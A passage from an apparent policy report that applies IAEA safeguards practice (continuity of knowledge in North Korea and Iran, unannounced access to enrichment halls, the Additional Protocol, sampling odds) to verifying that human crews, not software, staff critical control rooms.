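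The equipment would be a burden for a small inspectorate. If each control room needed about 20 sensors, as a CANDU reactor does, 100 rooms would need about 2,000. That is nearly three times as many as the IAEA's unattended systems had in 2016.

No combination of these sensors can show that operators decide for themselves, although timing could sometimes show that they do not. An operator who turned the key within two seconds of each of 300 software recommendations almost certainly did not consider them. A longer delay would prove very little, because an operator who knew about the test could wait before turning the key.

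## When the record breaks: continuity of knowledge in North Korea and Iran

Seals, cameras and unattended sensors maintain continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that lets inspectors rely on an earlier measurement. If a cask held 50 fuel assemblies when an inspector sealed it in March, and the seal is intact in September, she can report 50 assemblies without opening the cask. If somebody broke the seal in June, she knows only what the cask held before then.

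The IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge in North Korea and Iran. It could still recover much of what it needs to know in Iran, but the best evidence in North Korea disappeared within weeks.

### The fuel rods at Yongbyon

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992. The country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in one operation, from a few damaged fuel rods. The IAEA's samples pointed to several operations over several years, which suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. The likely source was a small reactor at Yongbyon that had been running since 1986 and was shut down for some weeks in 1989. American intelligence estimated at the time that if North Korea had replaced much of the fuel during that shutdown, it could have extracted enough plutonium for one or two bombs. North Korea said that nearly all the original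 fuel was still in the reactor.

The fuel could have settled the question. The reactor held about 8,000 rods, and uranium fuel builds up radioactive caesium and other products as long as it is in use. By 1994 an original rod would have had eight years' worth, and one loaded in 1989 no more than five.

To interpret such a measurement, however, an inspector must know where in the reactor the rod was, because fuel burns faster in the centre than at the edge. Suppose a rod at the edge burns at 60 per cent of the central rate. After eight years it has burned as much as a central rod does in 4.8 years, so it looks almost the same as a central rod that North Korea put in five years ago. The IAEA therefore asked to select about 300 rods from known positions as they came out and set them aside for measurement.

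North Korea refused, saying it had a special status under the NPT because it had announced its withdrawal in 1993 and then suspended it. In May 1994 it began unloading the reactor without the selection, and faster than the agency had expected. It offered its own method of storing the rods, which it said would allow later measurements, but the IAEA disagreed. In early June the agency told the UN Security Council that it could no longer establish whether North Korea had diverted fuel in the past.

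Inspectors were at Yongbyon during the unloading and could confirm that the rods were going into the storage pond. They had continuity of knowledge for that fuel, but they lost the evidence of what had happened in 1989 because it depended on how the rods were arranged.

Under a deal with the United States in October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme, and the IAEA kept the fuel rods under seal with inspectors on site. This lasted until December 2002, when North Korea removed the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It then extracted the plutonium and tested its first bomb in 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 to monitor another shutdown, and North Korea expelled them again in April 2009. Both times, other governments knew immediately from the broken seals, but they could not make North Korea let the inspectors back in.

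### How the IAEA lost track of Iran's uranium

Iran reduced the IAEA's monitoring in stages. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the extra monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. Cameras went on recording at some sites, but Iran kept the recordings. According to Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the Board later that year that this was seriously compromising the agency's ability to maintain continuity of knowledge. In June 2022 the cameras installed under the deal and the enrichment monitor at Natanz were removed. A state can fill a gap later by releasing recordings it withheld, but not if the cameras were no longer there to make them.

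Inspectors could still enter the enrichment plants. They were inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily before June 2025, according to *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* in The Business Times.

On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, after Iran had failed for years to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that the agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and had decided by the end of June to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

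Grossi and the Iranian foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo that September on how to resume inspections. Iran would report on the bombed plants and the material in them as soon as possible, and the agency would continue to give notice of its inspections at undamaged plants. Inspectors then visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant and four undamaged facilities in Tehran, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Iran refused other visits and did not send the report on the bombed plants. On 20 November the Board asked for regular accounts of Iran's uranium and centrifuges, and the same day Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated.

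The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped a second time. The prospects for resuming them briefly improved in June. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that the two sides had signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. According to the Iranian news site Tabnak, the final deal was to settle what would happen to the enriched uranium, and one option was to dilute it inside Iran under IAEA supervision. President Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July.

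The Board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) noted that this was the first such referral in 20 years, and that the Council was unlikely to act because Russia and China have vetoes. The agency's statute obliges the Board to report non-compliance, but the UK government's *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2026) says the Board held back several times to give Iran a chance to change course. Almost fifteen months passed between the finding and the referral.

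On 13 November 2026, the agency reported that it still could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. Six days later, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran had not changed its position by the end of the month.

### What is unknown, and what Bushehr shows

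The agency estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched to up to 60 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of that material, and the agency estimated the remaining 8 kg from the plants' operating records. If all 440.9 kg was at 60 per cent, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

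Nobody outside Iran can confirm where this uranium is or how much of it survived. The IAEA believes more than 200 kg remains at one site, according to Murphy. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* quoted Grossi as saying in June that the "widespread impression" was that the stockpile had not moved from Isfahan. That impression is weak support for such an important claim. Early in 2026, satellite images showed vehicles regularly passing the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored the uranium, but the images could not show what the vehicles were carrying.

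The agency knows even less about Iran's centrifuges, and this gap in its knowledge goes back further. Since February 2021, it has had no access to the workshops that make, assemble and test them. If Iran opened every workshop tomorrow, inspectors could count the machines they were shown, but they could not tell whether any were missing because they don't know how many Iran has built. That uncertainty makes the missing uranium more worrying, because Iran would need centrifuges to enrich it further for weapons.

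The IAEA never had a record for one Iranian plant. Iran declared the new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

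Bushehr is the exception. Inspectors visited the plant in the first three days of June 2026 and returned in September and October. According to Tabnak's version of the November report, they verified the stock of nuclear material and checked the design information. They also prepared to check spent fuel before its transfer to a new dry store, which Iran expects to happen in 2027. 72news.ru's *Иран допустил все инспекции МАГАТЭ на АЭС «Бушер» в 2026 году* (2026) reported a joint statement in which Russia, China and Iran said that Iran had allowed every inspection planned at the plant that year and presented this as evidence of good faith.

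The visits show that inspections can resume during a conflict. Iran had reported attacks on the Bushehr site as late as 27 April, and inspectors returned 35 days later. But the visits provide no information about the 440.9 kg, which was never at Bushehr. The plant is also easy for Iran to open to inspectors, because its location is well known and Russia helped to build it. A state under an operator requirement could similarly admit inspectors to its civilian power stations and keep them out of its weapons plants, so the inspectorate would have to draw a separate conclusion for each facility.

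### Iran's case against letting inspectors back

Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, has argued that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to Iranian state outlet Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

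Iran's more serious charge is that inspections help its attackers. It has accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, The Business Times reported. A deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the agency probably wanted to see the damage in order to assess how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). He ruled out access until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions had been met. The US State Department has also offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran says could tempt inspectors to spy.

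Iran also wants the agency to condemn the attacks. Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, said on 29 November that the agency could not demand inspections in the name of continuity of knowledge until it did so. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*, which quotes him, also reports that Iran has accused Grossi of passing sensitive information to the United States and Israel, but gives no evidence for the accusation.

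The agency replies that the safeguards agreement remains in force and that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. Grossi has said repeatedly that nobody should ever attack a nuclear facility. In a statement to the Board published by the IAEA (2026), he called such attacks "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo". Iran is asking for a formal condemnation of the two governments, and this statement of principle does not provide one. In October he proposed revising the Cairo agreement to deal with the damaged plants, and said the agency would consider Iran's legitimate concerns about safety and security. After the American offer of a reward, he wrote to Iran that inspectors would take steps to protect confidential information.

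The first attack came a day after the Board's finding, which helps to explain Iran's suspicion but does not show that inspectors supplied any targets. Even if no inspector has ever leaked anything, an accurate account of which tunnels still hold uranium would be useful to anyone planning another raid, and the agency reports to member states that include both the United States and Israel. Keeping inspectors out is also dangerous for Iran, because the longer the uranium goes unchecked, the easier it is for a hostile government to claim that Iran is making a bomb.

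Verifying a crew would put people in similar danger. The inspectorate for the illustrative control room would hold the names and faces of 25 operators, and perhaps their shifts. In June 2025 Israel killed a number of Iranian nuclear scientists, so a government at risk of attack would have good reason to keep such a list from foreigners. The inspectorate could reduce the danger by keeping the list in a sealed box at the plant and receiving shift records only after a delay. A month's delay would make the records nearly useless for an ambush, but the inspectorate would also take a month longer to discover an empty control room.

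### Finding the material and measuring it again

For uranium, a break in the record is serious but not necessarily permanent. The IAEA has told Iran that it needs a special report on the status of Iran's enriched uranium and updated design information for the damaged plants. Inspectors would then visit the places Iran named, measure the uranium there, compare the total with the estimate for June 2025 and put new seals on what they found.

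Because uranium lasts, inspectors can learn about the past by measuring it today. If they found all 440.9 kg at the right enrichment, it would hardly matter which tunnel it had been in for the past year and a half. The state could in theory have replaced stolen uranium with uranium it had enriched in secret, so inspectors would also look for chemical and isotopic differences.

Inspectors would probably be unable to account for all of the uranium. Suppose Iran produced 400 kg and said that the bombing had destroyed the rest. The missing 40.9 kg would contain up to 24.5 kg of uranium-235, just under the 25 kg that counts as a significant quantity. Inspectors could look for uranium in the rubble, but they might never recover enough to tell destruction from theft. They would also have to work in damaged tunnels, possibly among unexploded bombs. Even in peacetime, recovering the missing plutonium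 powder at the Tokai fuel factory was slow and expensive.

At Yongbyon, the rods that might have revealed the reactor's history no longer exist as fuel, but the graphite blocks around the fuel may still hold evidence of it. Neutrons gradually change impurities in the graphite, so inspectors can use samples to estimate all the plutonium a reactor has ever made. North Korea has not let them take such samples. The method is better at estimating a lifetime total than at showing what happened in a particular year, and the reactor has run for many years since 1994.

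### An unwatched month of shifts

The contrast between nuclear material and staffing is an inference, since nobody has tried to maintain continuity of knowledge for a crew. Suppose every sensor in the illustrative control room fails for 30 days, a period of 720 hours when the room should have had a full crew. When the inspector returns, she finds five qualified people at their posts, all the seals intact and the reactors running normally. She cannot determine from this evidence who was in the room at any point during the outage.

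The inspector can compare the plant's records and question the operators, but both sources depend on the host state. Grid data from the neighbouring country may show that the plant supplied electricity throughout the month, but software could have been running it. Such evidence can make her more or less suspicious, but it cannot replace the missing observation. While she could still find and measure uranium after a gap in monitoring, the unobserved hours of operation left nothing for her to measure.

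A gap in the staffing record is therefore permanent, and the inspectorate should say so in its reports. If the room had a full crew in each of the other 8,040 hours of the year, its compliance was between 91.8 and 100 per cent. Later inspections cannot narrow that range. A single score would hide it, so the annual report should give three figures: hours with a full crew, hours without one, and hours unknown.

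However, a permanent gap in the evidence need not mean permanent harm. Plutonium that a state diverts during an unwatched month can still become a bomb ten years later, but an unstaffed month usually ends when the crew returns. The exceptions are that the state might have installed software that can take control later, or tested a way of running the plant without people. The crew might also have lost some skill, although a month is probably too short for that to matter much. After an outage, the inspector would do better to examine the equipment and the operators than to argue about who was on shift, because both are still there to examine.

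This works for an isolated gap. But a state that can create gaps at will could run the plant without a crew for part of every month and bring everyone back before the inspector arrived. The parties would need to agree on rules against that before the first failure, while nobody knows whom the rules would favour.

### How long a gap to tolerate

Equipment fails, so a regime that treated every outage as a breach would soon accuse honest states. The parties should limit both the length of each outage and the total for the year. If they limited only the length, a state could fake a four-hour failure every day and leave a facility unmonitored for 1,460 hours, a sixth of the year. An annual limit of 44 hours, about 0.5 per cent of the year, would allow no more than eleven such failures.

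These limits are separate from the few minutes an operator may leave a post. A working camera records that absence, but if the camera is out, nobody knows whether the operator was there.

As with timeliness goals, the right limits depend on what the parties fear. A few unmonitored days a year matter little if the concern is the gradual loss of trained crews, but no limit that ordinary equipment can meet will reassure parties who fear a sudden takeover by software.

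### Sensors that do not fail together

Overlapping sensors would prevent most outages from leaving gaps in the record. Suppose the camera in the room and the gate at its door each fail for 1 per cent of the year, or about 88 hours. If the failures are independent, both will be out at once for less than an hour a year. With the camera out, the gate could still show that five listed people had gone in and not come out, though not which of them was at the controls.

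As at spent-fuel stores, the two devices must not be vulnerable to the same failure. If power cuts disabled both for ten hours a year, those cuts would account for almost all the time when neither was recording, so each device needs its own battery and storage. Both should also keep recording when the connection to the inspectorate fails, so that a cut cable delays the evidence but doesn't destroy it. The recordings would have to be stored in a box that the host state could not open without being noticed. Otherwise it could withhold them, as Iran did in 2021, or delete the inconvenient ones.

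### Who bears the doubt

Nuclear safeguards offer a useful precedent because doubt about diversion counts against the state, which has to provide the information and access needed to remove it. Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement covers the situation in which the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board made that finding in June 2025 without claiming proof that Iran had diverted anything. Tabnak likewise pointed out that the November 2026 report does not prove diversion.

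Staffing is harder because a state may have no means of removing the doubt. If all unknown hours counted as violations, an honest state would be guilty whenever a camera broke, and a rival could make it look guilty by sabotaging the sensors. If they all counted as compliance, every state would have a reason to let its sensors fail. A reasonable compromise would depend on the cause:

| Cause of the outage | How the unknown hours count |
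|---|---|
| The inspectorate's own equipment fails | Unknown, with no penalty |
| The host state cuts the power, blocks a repair or withholds recordings | Unstaffed, once the outage exceeds the agreed limit |
| Another state attacks the plant | Unknown until a fixed date after the last attack, then unstaffed if the host state still refuses access |
| Nobody can establish the cause | Unknown, but the hours use up the annual limit |

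The fixed date matters because governments disagree about when a war has ended. The heavy fighting in Iran wound down in April 2026, yet in November Iran still cited the war as its reason for refusing access. A treaty could instead count days since the last attack on the facility. The 35 days at Bushehr suggest that a few weeks can be enough, at least for a plant that is still working. The attacks began Iran's gap, and the agency withdrew its inspectors, but Iran's refusals prolonged it. Under these rules, a similar staffing gap would count as unknown at first and as unstaffed later.

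Unexplained outages would remain the easiest to abuse, but their number is evidence. If sensors at plants with honest operators fail twice a year on average, and the failures are independent, the chance of seven or more in one year is about 0.45 per cent. A plant with seven therefore deserves a close look, but not an automatic accusation. Among 100 plants with honest operators, about one every two years would reach seven by chance, and a faulty batch of cameras could cause that many failures at several plants in the same year.

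### Starting afresh

After a gap that exceeded the limit, the inspectorate would need to establish a new starting point, as it would for uranium by finding and weighing it. For the control room, the procedure could be:

1. Freeze the declared list of operators, so that the host state cannot add people to it during the check.
2. Compare the crew with the list, and test them on a simulated fault that the inspector chooses.
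3. Examine the seals, wiring and connections, and compare the control software with a copy that both sides sealed before the gap.
4. Watch the crew run the plant for a full shift without advisory software.
5. Replace or test every sensor, fit new seals and record the time at which monitoring resumes.

Comparing the software is the most important step and probably the hardest. A host state may refuse to let foreigners examine the code, and malicious software may be in a part of the system that nobody thought to copy. Without this step, the inspector can confirm that a competent crew is present but cannot rule out that something else has gained the power to give commands.

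If each restart took five inspectors three days, and each of 100 control rooms needed two restarts a year, the work would take 3,000 inspector-days a year. That is about a fifth of the time IAEA inspectors spent in the field in 2023 on all the nuclear material they safeguard. Better sensors would probably cost less than repeated restarts.

When monitoring restarts, the gap before it should stay in the plant's file. Otherwise, a state could automate the plant for a month, accept three days of inspection and begin again with a clean record. A second gap within a year should lead to more frequent visits.

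## Short-notice access: enrichment halls and the Additional Protocol

An inspectorate can visit a plant more often after a suspicious gap in the record, but extra visits achieve little if the host state has time to prepare. IAEA inspectors can therefore enter the centrifuge halls of declared enrichment plants without warning. Under the Additional Protocol, they can also go at short notice to places where a state has declared no nuclear material.

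### Unannounced visits to centrifuge halls

Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and they work in large linked groups called cascades. An operator could misuse the cascades to make highly enriched uranium for bombs, so inspectors want to see them. But the centrifuges' design is secret, partly for commercial reasons and partly because anyone who learned it could help another country build a bomb. Governments had good reason to worry about this by 1980, because a few years earlier the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands for his country's weapons programme.

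Six countries with an interest in the technology then looked for a way to let inspectors in without revealing the design. Australia, Japan, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany worked with the IAEA and Euratom in the Hexapartite Safeguards Project from 1980 to 1983. In an American contribution, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) considered the options for a plant the United States was planning at Portsmouth, Ohio. Each of its halls would hold 48 cascades, and the machines and pipes would leave little room to walk except along a central aisle.

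Gordon and colleagues asked what an inspector could discover only by entering an enrichment hall. She might find undeclared cylinders of uranium, extra points for feeding gas in or drawing it off, or changes to the pipes between the machines. With a radiation detector, she might also find highly enriched uranium in the pipes. The team considered 290 combinations of instruments, places and procedures, judged 84 practicable, and gave ten strategies as examples for closer study. Some options would have kept inspectors out of the hall. In one, plant staff would carry a sealed detector around while the inspector waited outside, but she would then need proof of where they had taken each reading. Of the measures the team selected, only visual inspection could confirm that the equipment and its operation matched the declaration.

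These were early judgements by a small group of specialists, who stressed that nobody had yet shown that any of the strategies would work. The United States cancelled the Portsmouth plant in 1985.

The project ended in a compromise called limited-frequency unannounced access. An inspector can ask without warning to enter a cascade hall, and the operator must let her in within two hours. A plant accepts between four and twelve such visits a year, depending on its size. The inspector follows a fixed route that the agency and the operator agreed on in advance, and looks for the kinds of change that Gordon and colleagues described.

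Two hours' notice gives staff time to cover sensitive parts. It probably doesn't weaken the inspection much, because removing illicit pipework and restoring the declared layout would take far longer.

This arrangement is the best precedent for a surprise visit to a control room, since it checks how a declared plant is running at that moment. Gordon and colleagues thought that access to the enrichment process would help to reveal highly enriched uranium, but not the production of more low-enriched uranium than the plant had declared. The machines would be working normally during such overproduction, and an inspector would have to notice the extra cylinders. A surprise visit to a control room could miss a violation in a similar way, because the room may look normal to a visitor even when software is giving the commands.

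### Arriving at the gate

Inspectors can also make surprise visits to facilities other than enrichment plants. The model text for comprehensive safeguards agreements, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), lets the agency make some of its routine inspections without notice, on the principle of random sampling. The agency must take the plant's operating programme into account. Where practicable, it must also tell the state roughly when to expect inspections, which makes them easier to anticipate.

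The IAEA's practice guide for states (2014) describes how such a visit works. At some plants, the inspectors hand the operator their written notification when they arrive at the gate. Some countries required a government official to attend every inspection, so inspectors would have had to wait for one to arrive, and several have changed their laws to make unannounced inspections easier. The agency and the plant may rehearse the procedure in field trials first.

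In one example from the guide, IAEA inspectors used to stay at certain reactor sites the whole time staff were moving spent fuel to dry storage. If the equipment broke down, they waited, sometimes for weeks. The agency replaced their continuous presence with cameras, remote monitoring and unannounced visits, and the operator began to report schedule changes electronically. According to the guide, this saved considerable effort without making safeguards less effective, though the agency was judging its own work. A control room operates all year, so an inspectorate has even more reason to avoid a continuous presence there.

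### What the Additional Protocol allows

Unannounced inspections cover declared plants, while the Additional Protocol is for finding what a state has not declared. It starts by requiring the state to declare more. Under Article 2, the state must describe every building on each nuclear site, including its contents if its use does not make them obvious, and provide a map. It must also report research on the fuel cycle, the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. It must update most of this by 15 May each year. If the agency suspects that a place outside a site is functionally related to it, the agency can ask what happens there and who is responsible.

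Article 4 sets out when inspectors may go and look, which the Protocol calls complementary access. Article 5 lists the places:

| Place | Reason for access | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a nuclear site | To check for undeclared material or activities | 24 hours, or 2 hours if inspectors are already on the site for other work |
| Mines, and places with certain other nuclear material | To check for undeclared material or activities | 24 hours |
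| A decommissioned facility | To confirm that it is out of use | 24 hours |
| Declared research centres, factories and similar places elsewhere | To resolve a question or an inconsistency | 24 hours |
| Any other location the agency names | To resolve a question or an inconsistency, by taking environmental samples | 24 hours |

The notice for a visit on a nuclear site can be less than two hours in exceptional cases, such as when a shipment is about to leave. The agency must give its reasons and planned activities in writing. If it has found an inconsistency, it must first let the state explain, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. The state may send officials with the inspectors, as long as the officials do not delay them.

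Two provisions of the Additional Protocol would seriously hinder checks on a crew. The agency may not use complementary access to verify declarations "mechanistically or systematically", which would rule out regular visits to the same control room. Access must also take place during regular working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and a state could argue that this means office hours, even at a plant that runs all night. The parties to an operator requirement would do better to copy the Hexapartite rules for the control room and model access to the rest of the site on the Additional Protocol.

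Article 6 allows inspectors on a nuclear site to look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and apply seals. Any other method needs the approval of the agency's Board. At some of the other places, inspectors may also examine records of nuclear material, production or shipping. In practice, they also take photographs and interview operators. The IAEA guide includes both activities, and describes a visit to a research reactor site at which the two-hour notice announced them.

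Article 7 provides for managed access, under which a state can ask for special arrangements to protect commercial information, keep people safe or avoid spreading knowledge of how to make weapons. These arrangements must still allow the agency to obtain credible assurance that nothing undeclared is at the location. At one location described in the guide, security staff escorted the inspectors and helped them choose camera angles that left out sensitive objects. The two sides then reviewed the photographs together.

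### How often the agency uses it

Inspectors made 78 complementary accesses in 2014, compared with more than 2,700 inspections and checks of plant design (IAEA, 2015). Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament website, quotes more recent figures of 140 complementary accesses, 2,262 inspections and 676 design checks, from a reporting period in which most of the pandemic restrictions that had hampered inspections were ended or eased.

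Part of the increase is probably due to the rise in the number of states with an Additional Protocol in force, from 125 in 2015 to 144 in mid-2025. Even so, 140 accesses are less than 5 per cent of the total, and about one a year for each of these states. The IAEA uses the method selectively, and in its planning relies on it especially to detect the steps towards a bomb that a state would take outside its declared plants.

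### Uranium at three cleared sites

Complementary access produced one of the agency's most important findings in Iran, which applied the Additional Protocol until February 2021. Inspectors visited three undeclared locations in 2019 and 2020: Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan. They found man-made uranium particles at all three, according to Grossi's June 2025 *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*.

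Iran had plenty of time to prepare for the inspections. Israel's prime minister publicly identified Turquzabad, a warehouse site near Tehran, in September 2018, some months before inspectors took samples there. The agency asked to visit Varamin and Marivan in January 2020. The Protocol requires only 24 hours' notice, but Iran refused access for seven months. It agreed in August, after the Board passed a resolution.

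According to Grossi, Iran had also tried to "sanitize" the locations, which made the agency's work harder. Iran did not remove every trace. Work with uranium spreads particles too small to see, which settle in cracks, in soil and on rubble. Laboratories can analyse individual particles and distinguish processed uranium from uranium that occurs naturally in the ground. Workers who demolish a building or scrape away the earth to hide such work would have to remove all the particles, because an inspector needs to find only a few.

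The particles showed that uranium had been at the three locations, but not how much or where it had gone. Iran either gave no explanation or gave one that the agency did not find technically credible. The agency concluded that the locations had belonged to a structured, undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, but it could not determine whether the material was still outside safeguards. It made this assessment nearly five years after the last of the visits.

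The IAEA also treats the absence of even minute traces of a material as evidence that nobody worked with it where inspectors took the samples.

### A crew can arrive before the inspector

The IAEA has never used short-notice access to check staffing, so applying it to the illustrative control room is an inference. An inspector who finds five operators at the controls can't use swab samples to tell whether they were there an hour earlier, because their absence would leave no particles.

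A surprise visit therefore works only if the inspector reaches the room before the crew does. The warning time runs from the moment the plant learns of the visit until she sees the controls. The summoning time is how long the plant needs to fill all five posts. The summoning times in this table are illustrative, and the last column assumes that she needs 20 minutes to get from the gate to the control room:

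| Where the missing crew is | Summoning time | Caught with 24 hours' notice? | Caught with 2 hours' notice? | Caught by an unannounced visit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a rest room on the site | 5 minutes | No | No | No |
| At home, on call | 1 hour | No | No | Yes |
| At work in another city | 4 hours | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dismissed or never trained | Months | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An inspection at 24 hours' notice would expose a state only if it no longer had enough operators. That is still worth checking, because a plant that has lost its trained crew cannot quickly return to human control. But even the two-hour Hexapartite limit is too long if the parties want to know whether people are running the plant when inspectors request access, because absent operators could drive to work before the inspectors enter. The limit works for pipes because they are hard to move in that time.

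An on-call crew also makes cheating less harmful, since the plant could still return to human control within an hour. The host state might save money by having one crew cover four plants. Visiting two of them at once would expose this, because the crew could reach only one in time.

### Keeping the warning short

The last column of the table depends on inspectors getting through the gate quickly. Nuclear plants have good reasons to check visitors, but the checks take time. The practice guide mentions an operator whose form asks for each inspector's height, weight, shoe size and head size, along with a medical certificate and a list of equipment. That plant collects the details in advance to speed up entry, but a host state could use the same questions to delay an inspector until the crew had arrived. The treaty should limit the time from gate to control room, perhaps to 15 minutes, and count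 any longer delay against the state unless there is a real emergency.

The operator may also learn of an inspection long before the inspector reaches the gate. If she flies in from Vienna and the plant is three hours' drive from the airport, the border police know about her hours before she arrives and could alert the operator. The Additional Protocol helps by requiring multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, so she does not have to apply before each visit. Inspectors who lived in the region, or were already in the country to visit several plants, would give even less warning if they kept their next destination to themselves.

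National law can lengthen the warning too. A US statute published by CounselStack, a legal research service, allows complementary access only after the government has given written notice to the owner or occupant of the location, which it must do as soon as possible after hearing from the IAEA. This notice is a reasonable courtesy in a search for uranium, but before a staffing check it would give the plant a chance to call in its crew.

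In one case in the guide, 24 hours' notice of an IAEA visit to a closed nuclear power station arrived towards the end of the day, when all the staff had gone home. The agency and the state agreed that future notices for such places would arrive early in the day, when somebody was likely to be there. A similar agreement would work against an inspector checking a control room, who would want to find out whether anybody was there at inconvenient times.

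### The odds of being caught

Suppose that inspectors make 12 surprise visits a year, the upper end of the Hexapartite range, and always reach the control room before a missing crew can. If a share *p* of the shifts is unstaffed, each visit has a chance of 1 − *p* of finding nothing wrong. The chance that at least one of *n* visits finds the room unstaffed is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the plant leaves 10 per cent of its shifts unstaffed, or about 110 a year, the chance of being caught at least once in a year is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72 per cent. If it leaves 3.3 per cent unstaffed, or about 36 a year, the chance falls to 33 per cent, though it rises to 70 per cent over three years. Under generous assumptions, 36 shifts is also the smallest number that an annual balance of operator-hours could detect.

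To raise the chance of detection to 95 per cent within a single year, inspectors would need 29 visits in the first case and 90 in the second. Surprise visits are therefore good at detecting a plant that regularly runs without its crew but poor at detecting one that does so occasionally. They may still deter occasional lapses, since even one discovery would be embarrassing and the host state could not easily blame it on measurement error.

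These figures assume that visits are equally likely at any hour. If inspectors came only in office hours, a state could leave the room empty every night and never be caught. The figures also fall if the plant sometimes fills the room before inspectors reach it. If it did so half the time, the 72 per cent would drop to 46.

A fixed 12 visits a year would also let the host state send the crew home after the last one, perhaps from September until January. With one visit in each calendar month, the state could do the same from the day of the visit until the month ended. The inspectorate could instead draw lots every day, with a 3.3 per cent chance of a visit. This would still average 12 visits a year, and a visit yesterday would not make one today any less likely. Some years would have seven visits and others 17, so the parties would have to accept an average instead of a maximum. The chance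 of catching a plant that left 10 per cent of its shifts unstaffed would be 70 per cent, almost the same as with a fixed number of visits.

Twelve visits a year to each of 100 control rooms would total 1,200, more than eight times the 140 complementary accesses in the recent count. If each visit took two inspectors one day, the visits would use 2,400 inspector-days, not counting travel, or about a sixth of the time IAEA inspectors spent in the field in 2023.

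An inspector who found an empty post would still not know why it was empty. A supervisor stepping out to look at a faulty pump is a lapse like the one at Byron, while an unlit room with nobody in it at 3 a.m. suggests a policy of leaving it unstaffed. The inspector should record which posts were empty and how long it took to fill them, and leave the question of motive to the parties.

### Freezing the record at the moment of notice

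The race matters much less if the inspectorate can establish who was in the room when it gave notice. The IAEA already does something similar at nuclear fuel factories. The operator sends details of incoming and outgoing material, normally every day, to a secure electronic mailbox, which protects them with time stamps and digital signatures. The operator then keeps the material on site for an agreed period, usually one to three working days. Inspectors who arrive at random can compare the material with what the operator declared before knowing they would come.

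For the control room, the procedure might be:

1. At the start of each shift, the plant sends the names of the five operators to the mailbox.
2. The gate counter and the other sensors keep a continuous record in a box that both sides have sealed.
3. When the inspectorate gives notice, the box marks the time and locks the previous 24 hours of the record, so that nobody can overwrite them.
4. The inspector compares the names, the record and the people she finds.

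Suppose the inspectorate gives notice at 2 a.m. and the inspector arrives at 4 to find five qualified people at work. The locked record shows that nobody went through the door between 10.05 p.m. and 2.40 a.m., and that five people then entered within 11 minutes. The crew arrived before the inspector, but the record shows that they came after the notice. The camera built for inspections in Brazil and Argentina covers the same kind of delay between notice and inspection.

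The names are also useful, because a state that had declared one crew and could reach only another would have to explain the substitution. But it could avoid this by always declaring the people who were on call, so the names are weak evidence without the door record. Just as a fuel factory keeps its material on site for a few days, the plant could be required to keep each crew available for an interview for a day after its shift. The inspector could then question people who had supposedly just gone home.

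A freeze takes very little effort, so the inspectorate could order many more freezes than visits. If it locked the record at 100 random moments a year and had genuine sensor data for each, it would have a 96 per cent chance of catching a plant that left 36 shifts unstaffed. Inspectors would need to visit after only some of the freezes, to check that nobody had tampered with the sensors.

The method depends on those sensors being accurate, because the box would lock a false reading as readily as a true one. The box must also protect its records from later changes. Researchers who study weapons have proposed hashed logs for this purpose, which are records with a short code that stops matching if anyone alters them.

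### What to examine inside

Inspectors checking that people run a facility would obviously ask for its rosters. Inspectors can see a nuclear plant's operating records during routine inspections, but Article 6 of the Additional Protocol does not mention examining records when they visit places on a nuclear site. A rule requiring human operators should name the duty roster, the shift log and the maintenance log, so that nobody can dispute an inspector's right to see them.

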